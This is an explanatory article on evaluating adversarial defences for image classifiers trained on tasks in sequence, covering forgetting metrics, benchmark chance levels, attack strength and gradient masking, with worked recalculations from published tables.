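# Evaluating adversarial defences when a model learns tasks in sequence

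## What is being tested when a defended model keeps learning?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give the right answer on inputs that someone has slightly altered to make it fail. Continual learning is the training of one model on a series of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. In a smaller body of work, they take an image classifier that a defence has made robust, train it on further tasks, and measure how much robustness remains on the earlier ones. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* that this robustness disappears easily once the network's weights change to fit new tasks.

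### Adversarial examples and the defences against them

To make an adversarial example, an attacker starts with an input the model labels correctly, such as a photograph of a cat, and looks for a second image that a person couldn't tell from the first but that the model labels differently. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that nobody has a good operational definition of "imperceptibly similar", so researchers usually use a numerical limit instead, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). Under the l-infinity norm, the usual choice in this field, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Each change is small, but the attacker can coordinate changes to all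 the values at once, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget, so every claim of robustness is relative to an attack and a budget.

The best-known defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

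$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\ \theta)\Big]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, 𝔼 for the average over all such pairs, and L for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. δ is a change to the image that may shift no pixel value by more than ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the training program solves neither part exactly. It runs an attack for a few steps against the current weights, replaces the original images with the altered ones, takes an ordinary training step on them, and repeats the process with the next batch.

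With this procedure, Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a robust network needs considerably more capacity than one that only classifies unaltered images, because its decision boundary must stay outside a neighbourhood around each data point. This poses a difficulty for continual learning, where many tasks have to share one network's capacity.

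The term "adversarial training" also covers weaker procedures. Ru and colleagues use it for adding examples from a fast, single-step attack to the training data, which approximates the inner maximisation much more roughly. Two experiments that both use "adversarial training" can therefore start from quite different levels of protection.

Zhang and colleagues based their defence, TRADES, on dividing errors under attack into natural errors, where the model is already wrong about the unaltered input, and boundary errors, where the model is right but the decision boundary passes within ε of the input. The TRADES loss has one term for accuracy on unaltered inputs and another that penalises any difference between the model's outputs on an input and its attacked version. An adjustable weight sets the balance between the two terms.

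Input gradient regularisation needs no attack during training. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ H(y,\hat{y}) + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_x H(y,\hat{y}) \rVert_2^2$$

H is the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, between the true labels y and the predictions ŷ. The second term is the squared size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, in other words how steeply the loss climbs as the pixels change, and λ sets how much that steepness counts. The idea goes back to 1992, when Drucker and Le Cun called it double backpropagation. (Ru and colleagues, who use it as their main defence, write the penalty without the square.)

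The penalty controls the slope at the data point itself but guarantees nothing about the loss surface a little further out, where the attacker will also look. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the regularised models held up well against adversarial examples made for other models but seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, in which the attacker can use the model's own gradients. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, combining this penalty with adversarial training gave the most robustness to white-box attacks.

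### Learning one task after another

When a neural network trains on a second task, its weights move to wherever the loss on that task is low, and nothing in the procedure keeps them near the values that worked for the first. The resulting collapse in performance on earlier tasks is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces its history. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the damage might be mild, since the effects of many small weight changes on old tasks could largely cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found drastic forgetting even after a little training on new data. Limited capacity does not explain it, because the same network can learn both tasks when the training data alternate between them.

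The obvious remedy is to train on everything again. According to van de Ven and colleagues, practitioners in industry tend to do this, periodically retraining the whole network from scratch despite the expense. Retraining also requires that they still have the old data. Adversarial training makes it even more expensive, because an attack must run at every training step. Preventing forgetting also has a drawback, because a network that firmly retains old tasks often learns new ones less well, a tension known as the stability-plasticity dilemma.

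The problem's difficulty depends on what the model receives at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and illustrates them with Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on).

| Setting | What the model receives | What it must answer on Split MNIST |
|---|---|---|
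| Task-incremental | The image and the identity of its task | Which of the two digits in that task it is |
| Domain-incremental | The image only | Whether the digit is even or odd |
| Class-incremental | The image only | Which of all the digits seen so far it is |

In the domain-incremental setting, the possible answers stay the same while the kind of input changes, as when a car learns to drive in sunshine and then in snow. Class-incremental learning is harder because the model must tell apart classes that it never saw together. For example, if it learned cats and dogs first and cows and horses later, it must distinguish a cat from a cow.

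In the task-incremental setting, one can train a separate network for each task and pick the right one at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues note that this avoids forgetting entirely. It would also avoid any loss of robustness, since each network's weights stay fixed after training. A task-incremental result is therefore interesting only to the extent that the tasks share weights.

The choice of setting also changes what an attacker can do. After a model has learned ten tasks of ten classes each, an adversarial image of a cat has nine wrong labels to reach if the task is known and ninety-nine if it isn't. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both the task-incremental and class-incremental settings. On their two photographic benchmarks, Ru and colleagues give each task its own output layer, so those experiments use the easier,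 task-incremental setting.

### The main families of continual-learning methods

Weight regularisation slows changes to the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced its best-known form, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC adds a quadratic penalty for moving a weight away from its old value, scaled by an estimate of that weight's importance, the Fisher information. Synaptic intelligence (SI) instead estimates importance during training, from each weight's effect on the loss. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested EWC on unattacked data from two MNIST variants and found that it forgot much less than plain training but learned new tasks slightly less well.

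Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores some examples from each earlier task and uses them to check every update. If an update would raise the loss on the stored examples, GEM changes the update's direction so that it doesn't. A-GEM needs less computation because it checks the average loss on the stored examples rather than each task's loss separately.

Gradient projection removes from each update the part that would disturb old tasks. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) does this for all the weights of the model together, gradient projection memory (GPM) layer by layer. GPM works as follows. After a task, it passes a sample of that task's data through the network, records the input X that reaches each layer, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in X. It then restricts every later weight change ΔW in that layer to directions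 at right angles to these, so that

$$X\,\Delta W \approx 0.$$

On old data, a layer's output is its input X multiplied by the weights, followed by a fixed activation function. If X multiplied by the change in the weights is zero in every layer, the network's answers on that data stay the same. The store of protected directions grows with each task, which leaves less freedom for learning.

Replay is the simplest family. Experience replay (ER) keeps a small buffer of earlier examples and mixes them into the training on new tasks. DER++ also stores the outputs the model gave for those examples at the time, and trains the model to reproduce them along with the correct labels. Replay is easy to combine with adversarial training. Mi and colleagues write the combination as the min-max problem above, with data drawn from the current task plus the buffer.

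These methods were designed to preserve clean accuracy, which does not guarantee that they also preserve robustness. A very small example shows why.

### Why one test of a fixed model is not enough

Suppose a classifier takes two input values, computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Its weights are (1, 0), so the input (1, 0) has a score of 1. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.25 can only lower the score to 0.75. The answer is still "yes", so the model is robust on this input.

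Now training on a new task changes the weights to (1, 5). The score on the old input is still 1, so a measurement of clean accuracy would show no forgetting. But the attacker can now lower the score by 0.25 × (1 + 5) = 1.5, to −0.5, which flips the answer. The GPM rule permits this change in the weights, (0, 5), because it is at right angles to the old input.

The split between natural and boundary errors puts the same point in general terms. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues,

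$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}},$$

where the left side is the error rate under the worst allowed change, and the right side adds up the natural and the boundary errors. Ordinary forgetting raises the natural error, and robustness suffers with it, since a model that is wrong about the unaltered image cannot be right about it under attack. But the boundary error can also rise alone, when the decision boundary drifts towards the old data without crossing it. Standard continual-learning tests on unaltered images cannot detect this.

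Keeping the defence on during later tasks does not guarantee protection on earlier ones either. The min-max formula averages over the training data, so training on the seventh task optimises for robustness around that task's images, not around images from the first. Replay adds old images to the average, but only the few in the buffer.

A robustness score applies only to the weights that were tested. A defence may do well in a single test on a fixed model, but that test does not measure how robust the model will be ten tasks later. Measuring that requires attacking the model again on the old tasks after its weights have changed.

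New classes, new tasks or new kinds of attack can arrive over time in this research, and similar titles make these problems easy to confuse. In the problem described so far, new classes or tasks arrive while the type of attack and its budget stay fixed. In a second line of work, the classification task stays the same and new kinds of attack arrive, so a model trained to resist one kind of perturbation has to learn to resist another without losing its resistance to the first. Mi and colleagues explicitly separate their problem from this second one.

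In the third case, the attacker interferes with training. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, showed that an insider can make a model forget more by controlling only which stored examples a replay method reuses, without altering any image or label. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, manipulated the training data of one step in the sequence in ways that made it harder for the model to learn that step or a later one. Robust accuracy measures neither danger, because it assumes untampered training data and an attacker who can alter only the inputs at test time.

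## How is robustness scored across a sequence of tasks?

A model that learns ten tasks in sequence has a new set of weights at the end of each task. Researchers test all ten sets and arrange the results in an accuracy matrix, a format from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), which introduced GEM.

### The accuracy matrix

The entry $R_{t,i}$ is the model's test accuracy on task i after it has finished learning task t. Each row is a stage of training and each column is a task. The diagonal entries $R_{i,i}$ give the accuracy on each task right after the model trains on it, and the entries below the diagonal show how later training changed that accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the entries above the diagonal, which are for tasks the model hasn't trained on yet, to calculate forward transfer, the effect of earlier learning on later tasks. The robustness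 experiments discussed here don't report forward transfer.

Scoring robustness takes a second matrix of the same shape. Ru and colleagues measure accuracy on the test images of earlier tasks, then perturb those images and measure it again. The attack has to be rerun for every entry, because an adversarial image made against the weights after task 1 is not a fair test of the weights after task 10. This takes a lot of compute. For ten tasks, the bottom row alone requires ten attack runs, the bottom row and the diagonal 19, and everything on or below the diagonal 55.

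This invented example has three tasks. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, both in per cent.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 95 / 60 | – | – |
| After learning task 2 | 90 / 64 | 94 / 58 | – |
| After learning task 3 | 88 / 30 | 91 / 34 | 96 / 62 |

### Average accuracy, backward transfer and forgetting

Average accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the bottom row, and backward transfer (BWT) is the mean change on the earlier tasks since the model learned each of them. With T tasks,

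$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}, \qquad \mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

In the example, average accuracy on clean images is (88 + 91 + 96)/3 = 91.7% and backward transfer is (−7 − 3)/2 = −5 points, so the model forgot little on clean images. It forgot much more on attacked images, where average accuracy is (30 + 34 + 62)/3 = 42% and backward transfer is (−30 − 24)/2 = −27 points.

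The other common measure starts from the best accuracy the model ever had on a task, which need not be its accuracy just after learning it. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018), defined forgetting this way, and Mi and colleagues use their definition:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,i} - R_{T,i}\right).$$

In the example, robust accuracy on task 1 rose from 60% to 64% while the model learned task 2, so the drop on that task counts as 34 points instead of 30. Forgetting on attacked images is therefore (34 + 24)/2 = 29 points. F has the opposite sign to BWT, so a higher F is worse. F is always at least as large as the loss that backward transfer records, because the maximum is taken over values that include the accuracy just after learning.

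Definitions of these metrics vary between papers. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) defines backward transfer as the average of the entries below the diagonal, with nothing subtracted. In the example, this gives a robust backward transfer of (64 + 30 + 34)/3 = 42.7%, whereas the usual definition gives −27 points. The same paper calculates accuracy by averaging every entry on or below the diagonal, which gives 51.3% instead of 42%.

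### Recovering the defended baseline from a published table

Many papers report average accuracy and backward transfer but leave out the diagonal of the matrix, which shows how robust the model was on each task just after learning it. Readers can still calculate the mean of the diagonal from the two reported numbers.

To derive it, multiply the definition of backward transfer by T − 1. The sum can then run over all T tasks instead of T − 1, since the extra term is $R_{T,T} - R_{T,T} = 0$. This gives

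$$(T-1)\,\mathrm{BWT} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{i,i}.$$

The first sum on the right is T times the average accuracy. The second is T times the mean accuracy just after learning, here written LA. Dividing by T and rearranging,

$$\mathrm{LA} = \mathrm{ACC} - \frac{T-1}{T}\,\mathrm{BWT}.$$

For the attacked images in the example, this gives 42 + (2/3) × 27 = 60%, the mean of 60, 58 and 62. Some authors report this quantity directly. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024), for instance, lists it as "average learning accuracy".

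Applied to robust accuracy, LA is one of the two kinds of defended baseline, the one measured right after the model learns each task. Ru and colleagues defended a model with input gradient regularisation on ten tasks from CIFAR100 and tested it with AutoAttack, a battery of four attacks. With GPM as the continual-learning method, they report an average accuracy of 34.4% and a backward transfer of −0.13, or −13 points, so the baseline is 34.4 + 0.9 × 13 = 46.1%. With no continual-learning method, the figures are 10.3% and −45 points, which gives a baseline of 50.8%. The model with GPM was therefore about five points less robust on new tasks, but it lost much less of that robustness as it learned later ones. Because Ru and colleagues round backward transfer to two decimals, the calculated baselines are accurate to about half a point.

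The 46.1% already includes any harm GPM does to the learning of new tasks, so it is the baseline for this pairing of defence and method. The 50.8% is probably closer to what the defence achieves when nothing constrains the weights.

The identity also helps catch errors, since LA can't exceed 100%. In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) use a second network to generate separate weights for each task. For one version of this method, they report 67.45% average clean accuracy on the same benchmark and a backward transfer of −0.41. If −0.41 were a fraction, like the values they copied from Ru and colleagues into the same column, the mean accuracy just after learning would be about 104%. It must be in percentage points, which makes that mean 67.8%. Elsewhere in the paper they print backward transfers of −5.29 and −8.39, which can't be fractions either. This version of SHIELD therefore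 loses less than half a point, while plain training loses 49 points, even though the printed values of −0.41 and −0.49 look similar.

### Why low forgetting can mislead

A model can only lose robustness that it once had, so a badly trained model can still score well on forgetting. If its robust accuracy never rises above 10% on any task, its forgetting can't exceed 10 points, and a ranking by forgetting will put it near the top.

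This happened in Mi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR10, in the class-incremental setting with a buffer of 200 examples. They combined experience replay with five versions of adversarial training and attacked the trained models with PGD-20, which takes 20 small steps along the model's gradients. The version called SCORE had by far the lowest forgetting on attacked images, at 18.96 points, compared with 69.58 for standard adversarial training. But its final robust accuracy was 2.40%, compared with 17.86% for standard adversarial training.

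The identity shows what went wrong. As F is never smaller than the loss in backward transfer, replacing −BWT with F gives an upper limit on the baseline:

$$\mathrm{LA} \le \mathrm{ACC} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,F.$$

With five tasks, the limit is 2.40 + 0.8 × 18.96 = 17.6% for SCORE and 73.5% for standard adversarial training. The SCORE model was never very robust, even on tasks it had just learned. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* suggest that SCORE's settings were probably unsuitable for continual learning.

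Chaudhry and colleagues named this kind of failure intransigence, the inability to learn new tasks. They measure it as the gap between a reference model's accuracy on a task and the continual learner's accuracy just after training on it. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) uses joint training as the reference and finds that methods with less regularisation tend to do better on this measure. Plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, does best. The two baselines recovered from Ru and colleagues' table, 46.1% with GPM and 50.8% without it, follow the same pattern under attack.

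Average robust accuracy is the safer single measure because it falls both when a model fails to learn a task and when it forgets one. It doesn't show which of the two happened, so a useful table also includes either backward transfer or the robust accuracy on each task just after the model learned it (the diagonal of the accuracy matrix).

### Three gaps, worked for one experiment

Mi and colleagues define three further measures, each of which compares a defended model with something else. Clean relative decrease is the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs a continual learner. Forgetting relative increase is the extra forgetting, on clean images, that adversarial training causes. Robust relative decrease compares continual learning with joint training, and asks how much less robust accuracy the defence adds in the first case than in the second:

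$$\mathrm{RRD} = \left(\tilde{A}^{\,\text{joint}} - A^{\text{joint}}\right) - \left(\tilde{A} - A\right).$$

A is the average accuracy on attacked images at the end of training, and the tilde marks the model with adversarial training. The reported value for each of the three measures is the mean of the class-incremental and task-incremental results.

The table below shows how they are calculated for experience replay with a 200-example buffer on CIFAR10, under PGD-20 with a budget of 8/255. All numbers are percentages or percentage points.

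| Measure | Class-incremental | Task-incremental | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy lost | 48.80 − 28.18 = 20.62 | 92.89 − 84.49 = 8.40 | 14.51 |
| Forgetting added | 80.58 − 60.00 = 20.58 | 10.23 − 5.00 = 5.23 | 12.91 |
| Robustness gap, by the formula | 50.93 − (17.86 − 0.27) = 33.34 | 74.63 − (44.30 − 0.01) = 30.34 | 31.84 |
| Robustness gap, plain difference | 50.93 − 17.86 = 33.07 | 74.63 − 44.30 = 30.33 | 31.70 |

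The first two means match the published ones. For the third measure, Mi and colleagues report 31.70, which is the difference between the two defended models, not the result of their own formula. The discrepancy is small in this row because the undefended models have almost no robust accuracy to subtract. It is larger for plain sequential training without a buffer, where they report 41.10 and the formula gives 45.9.

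Adversarial training lowers this learner's clean accuracy by more than 20 points when the learner must choose among all the classes, and by about eight when it knows the task. The published figure of 14.51 is the mean of the two drops, so it represents neither setting well.

The robustness gap uses the second kind of defended baseline, joint training. In the task-incremental setting the two kinds nearly agree. Joint training reaches 74.63%, and the just-learned baseline is at most 44.30 + 0.8 × 36.89 = 73.8%, using the limit derived above. In the class-incremental setting they differ much more, at 50.93% for joint training and up to 73.5% just after learning. This is probably because a jointly trained model has to tell ten classes apart, while a continual learner fresh from a task does well on the two classes it has just seen by heavily favouring them. The same class-incremental experiment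 therefore shows a loss of 33 points against joint training, but as much as 56 against the just-learned baseline.

*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) raises a related objection, that forgetting scores count any drop in accuracy, including drops caused by confusion between similar classes. A model that has learned lorries may mislabel a few of them once it also learns cars, without having forgotten anything about lorries. The effect should be stronger under attack, since each new class adds another wrong label that an attack can produce. Some of the robustness that a class-incremental learner appears to forget is therefore lost because classification is harder with more classes, which also makes a jointly trained model less robust.

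### The benchmarks and their chance levels

Six benchmarks recur in this research. Each turns an existing image collection into a sequence of tasks. The chance levels below follow from the number of classes, assuming each class has the same number of test images.

| Benchmark | Tasks and classes | Chance, task known | Chance, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 10 tasks, the same 10 digits | 10% | 10% |
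| Rotated MNIST | 10 tasks, the same 10 digits | 10% | 10% |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 5 tasks of 2 classes | 50% | 10% |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 10 tasks of 10 classes | 10% | 1% |
| Split-miniImageNet | 10 tasks of 5 classes | 20% | 2% |
| Split-Tiny-ImageNet | 10 tasks of 20 classes | 5% | 0.5% |

An attack can push a model's accuracy well below chance. In the task-incremental version of Split-CIFAR10, where guessing would give 50%, undefended experience replay scored 0.01% on attacked images. A model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer scores exactly at chance, and no attack can change that. Robust accuracy near chance may therefore mean only that the model has stopped using its input. Experience replay with adversarial training reached 44.30%, which is poor by this standard because always naming the first class of each pair would have scored 50%.

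When the task is unknown, a model that answers perfectly on the last task and gets everything else wrong has an average accuracy of 1/T, which is 20% on Split-CIFAR10. Plain sequential training gets almost exactly this on clean images, at 19.66%. The 17.86% robust accuracy in the worked example is below 20%, so the average alone isn't enough to show that the model kept any robustness on the first four tasks.

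Permuted MNIST makes each task by shuffling the pixels of every digit image in one fixed way. The tasks are equally hard for a fully connected network, so a fall in accuracy can't come from a harder task. But the shuffled images have no visible shapes, so success on them is weak evidence about performance on photographs. The benchmark is also an easier test of the shared weights than it seems, because Ru and colleagues give every task its own first layer, and reordering the weights in that layer can cancel the shuffle exactly. In principle, one set of shared weights could then serve all ten tasks with the same robustness on each, because the perturbation budget applies equally to every pixel. Ordinary training doesn't find this solution (it ended at 14.1% under AutoAttack).

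Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle for each task. The images still look like digits, and neighbouring tasks have much in common, so researchers can use it to test whether learning later tasks helps earlier ones. Every task has the same ten digits, so the benchmark doesn't cover the addition of new classes.

Each task in the four split benchmarks consists entirely of new classes. Split-CIFAR10 has the most data, with 5,000 training images per class, so a defence has a reasonable chance of working before the model starts to forget earlier tasks. However, its five tasks are too few to show how a method performs over a long sequence, and with only two classes per task, a successful score is not far above chance.

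Split-CIFAR100 has twice as many tasks but only 500 training images per class, so a low score may reflect a defence that was weak from the start. The recovered baseline is most useful here. The test sets are also small, with 100 images per class, or 1,000 per task. At a robust accuracy around 35%, the choice of test images alone gives a single matrix entry a standard error of about 1.5 points, so small differences between methods on one task mean little. Averaging over ten tasks reduces the standard error to about half a point.

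Split-miniImageNet is a selection of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Krukowski and colleagues describe it as 20 groups of five classes and use the first ten groups to match Ru and colleagues' set-up. It tests whether a method still works on more varied images and a deeper network. It can't separate weak methods from one another, because most of those that Ru and colleagues tried soon fell close to the accuracy of guessing. Ru and colleagues therefore did not calculate backward transfer on it, and the defended baseline can't be recovered without that figure.

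Split-Tiny-ImageNet has the most classes, 200, again with 500 training images each. It is the hardest test of whether a model can tell many classes apart under attack, but robust accuracy can be so low that forgetting can barely reduce it further. Papers divide the dataset into different numbers of tasks. Mi and colleagues use ten tasks of 20 classes, as in the table, while Krukowski and colleagues use 40 tasks of five. If the model is told which task an image belongs to, this raises the chance level from 5% to 20%.

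## Which attacks are strong enough to trust the score?

A model with 75% robust accuracy under one attack might score much lower under a stronger attack with the same budget. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, which is the share of images the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Most robust accuracies reported in this field were measured with three attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack.

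### From one step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)\big).$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no attack with the same budget could do better than a single FGSM step. In the earlier two-input example with weights (1, 5), that step lowers the score by 1.5, the largest drop possible within the budget. But a deep network's loss is curved, so a gradient measured at the original image may point the wrong way once the pixels have moved by ε.

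PGD, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used in adversarial training, takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k},y;\theta)\big)\Big).$$

α is the step size, and Π pulls any pixel value that has moved too far back to the edge of the budget. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful tester repeats it from several.

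A poor choice of step size or number of steps can make PGD much weaker than its budget allows. After K steps of size α from the original image, no pixel value has moved by more than Kα, so a short run of small steps never reaches the edge of the budget ε. If α is 2ε or more, every step moves each pixel value to one of its two limits, and the attack never tests the values in between. Mi and colleagues avoid both problems by taking 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range two and a half times.

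### What AutoAttack adds

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove this dependence on settings. The standard version runs four attacks and fixes every setting except the budget, which the tester chooses.

**APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size while maximising the cross-entropy loss. Each update combines an ordinary PGD step, z, with some momentum from the previous move:

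$$z = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^k + \eta^k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k))\big), \qquad x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^k + a(z-x^k) + (1-a)(x^k - x^{k-1})\big),$$

with a = 0.75. The step size η starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, if the loss has stopped improving enough, the program halves η and restarts from the best point so far. The search therefore begins with large jumps and ends with small corrections.

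**Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different loss, once for each of several wrong classes. Let z now stand for the network's raw outputs, one per class, with π₁ the class with the highest output, π₂ the second highest and so on. For the true class y and a target class t, the loss is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The numerator is the true class's lead over the target. The denominator keeps the loss unchanged when all the outputs are multiplied by the same number. Cross-entropy lacks this property, and when a network's outputs are very far apart, its gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. An attack that follows the gradient's sign then has no direction to move in. The formula needs at least four classes.

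**Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. It treats the network as linear around the current point, where the l-infinity distance to the boundary with class t is about

$$\frac{|z_y - z_t|}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_t)\rVert_1}.$$

The attack moves the image to the estimated boundary, recalculates the estimate, and steers the image back towards the original to keep the change small. It succeeds if the final change fits within ε.

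**Square** uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, runs the model on the result, and keeps the change only if the true class's lead shrinks. It makes up to 5,000 attempts per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(a)}) = y_i\big],$$

where $x_i^{(a)}$ is the result of attack a on image i, and the bracket counts as 1 if the model f still gives the right label. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 3 out of ten and another breaks images 3 to 5. Each leaves 70% accuracy, but together they leave 50%. An attacker needs only one success per image and can choose the method image by image, so 50% is the better estimate.

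AutoAttack was still the main strong attack in the 2025 studies discussed here. Mi and colleagues call it reliable for deterministic defences such as adversarial training. It takes a lot of compute, though. Krukowski and colleagues averaged their AutoAttack results over two training runs and most of their other results over five.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

FGSM, PGD and three of AutoAttack's four components depend on the model's gradients. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes these gradients useless without moving the decision boundary further from the data. The attack then fails, and the model looks robust although adversarial examples still exist within the budget.

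In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that had been accepted at one machine-learning conference and claimed security against white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They described three causes of obfuscated gradients: operations that have no useful gradient, randomness that changes the gradient between runs, and very deep computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

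They also listed signs that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- An attack without access to gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

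Each sign is a result that a working attack shouldn't produce. For instance, PGD can produce any image that FGSM can with the same budget, so it should lower accuracy at least as much. These comparisons are valid only if the attacks differ in a single respect, but the published tables often change the budget along with the algorithm.

### The budgets in the published studies

| Study and benchmark | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
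|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues, Permuted and Rotated MNIST | 25/255 | apparently 40/255, in steps of 2/255 | 20/255 |
| Ru and colleagues, Split-CIFAR100 | 4/255 | apparently 4/255, in steps of 1/255 | 2/255 |
| Ru and colleagues, Split-miniImageNet | 2/255 | apparently 4/255, in steps of 1/255 | 2/255 |
| Krukowski and colleagues, Split-Tiny-ImageNet | 4/255 | 2/255, in 100 steps of 4/255 | 2/255 |
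| Mi and colleagues, all benchmarks | not used | 8/255, in 20 steps of 2/255 | 8/255 |

Ru and colleagues give two numbers for PGD, under the symbols ξ and δ, without defining either. They use ξ for the size of FGSM's single step, so ξ is probably PGD's step size and δ its perturbation budget. They also don't give the number of steps. Krukowski and colleagues noticed this when they reused the settings on the four shared benchmarks, and chose 100 steps themselves.

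Ru and colleagues also use small AutoAttack budgets, roughly a quarter of the common 8/255 for CIFAR images and 0.3 (about 76/255) for MNIST. They explain that with typical budgets, every method they tried, including their own, lost much of its robustness after two or three new tasks, so they reduced the budgets until "the advantage of the proposed method becomes evident". They state this choice openly, but it means the strength of the test depended partly on the results. Their rankings hold for small perturbations, and by their own account the differences between methods mostly disappear at ordinary ones.

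### A gap of 63 points between two attacks

On Permuted MNIST, Ru and colleagues trained a model with input gradient regularisation as the defence and GEM as the continual-learning method. After ten tasks, it correctly classified 96.4% of unaltered images, 75.5% after PGD and 12.1% after AutoAttack. Judged by PGD alone, GEM was slightly more robust than GPM, which scored 72.9%. Under AutoAttack, however, GPM still scored 70.4%, while GEM did worse than plain training with no protection against forgetting.

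The difference in budget can't explain this, because AutoAttack apparently had half of PGD's budget and should have done less damage. Every method in the table also faced the same settings, and GPM's scores under the two attacks differ by only 2.5 points.

The just-learned baselines, recovered with the identity from the previous section, show when the gap opened:

| Method | Just learned, PGD | Just learned, AutoAttack | End of sequence, PGD | End of sequence, AutoAttack |
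|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 82.0% | 81.6% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| GEM | 83.6% | 77.8% | 75.5% | 12.1% |
| GPM | 81.9% | 80.3% | 72.9% | 70.4% |

On tasks the GEM model had just learned, the results under PGD and AutoAttack were about six points apart. By the end of the sequence, they were 63 points apart. A researcher who compared the attacks only on newly learned tasks would have found PGD nearly as strong as AutoAttack, and might reasonably have dropped AutoAttack, the slower of the two, to save time. The choice of attack therefore needs checking again on the old tasks at the end of the sequence.

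Gradient masking that develops during training would produce this pattern. FGSM (72.8%) and PGD both failed, but AutoAttack includes one attack that ignores gradients and a loss that still works when the outputs are far apart. Input gradient regularisation allows this masking because, on images it classifies correctly, a network can reduce the penalised slope by scaling up all its outputs, which doesn't move the decision boundary. But every method in the table used this defence, so something about GEM must also contribute.

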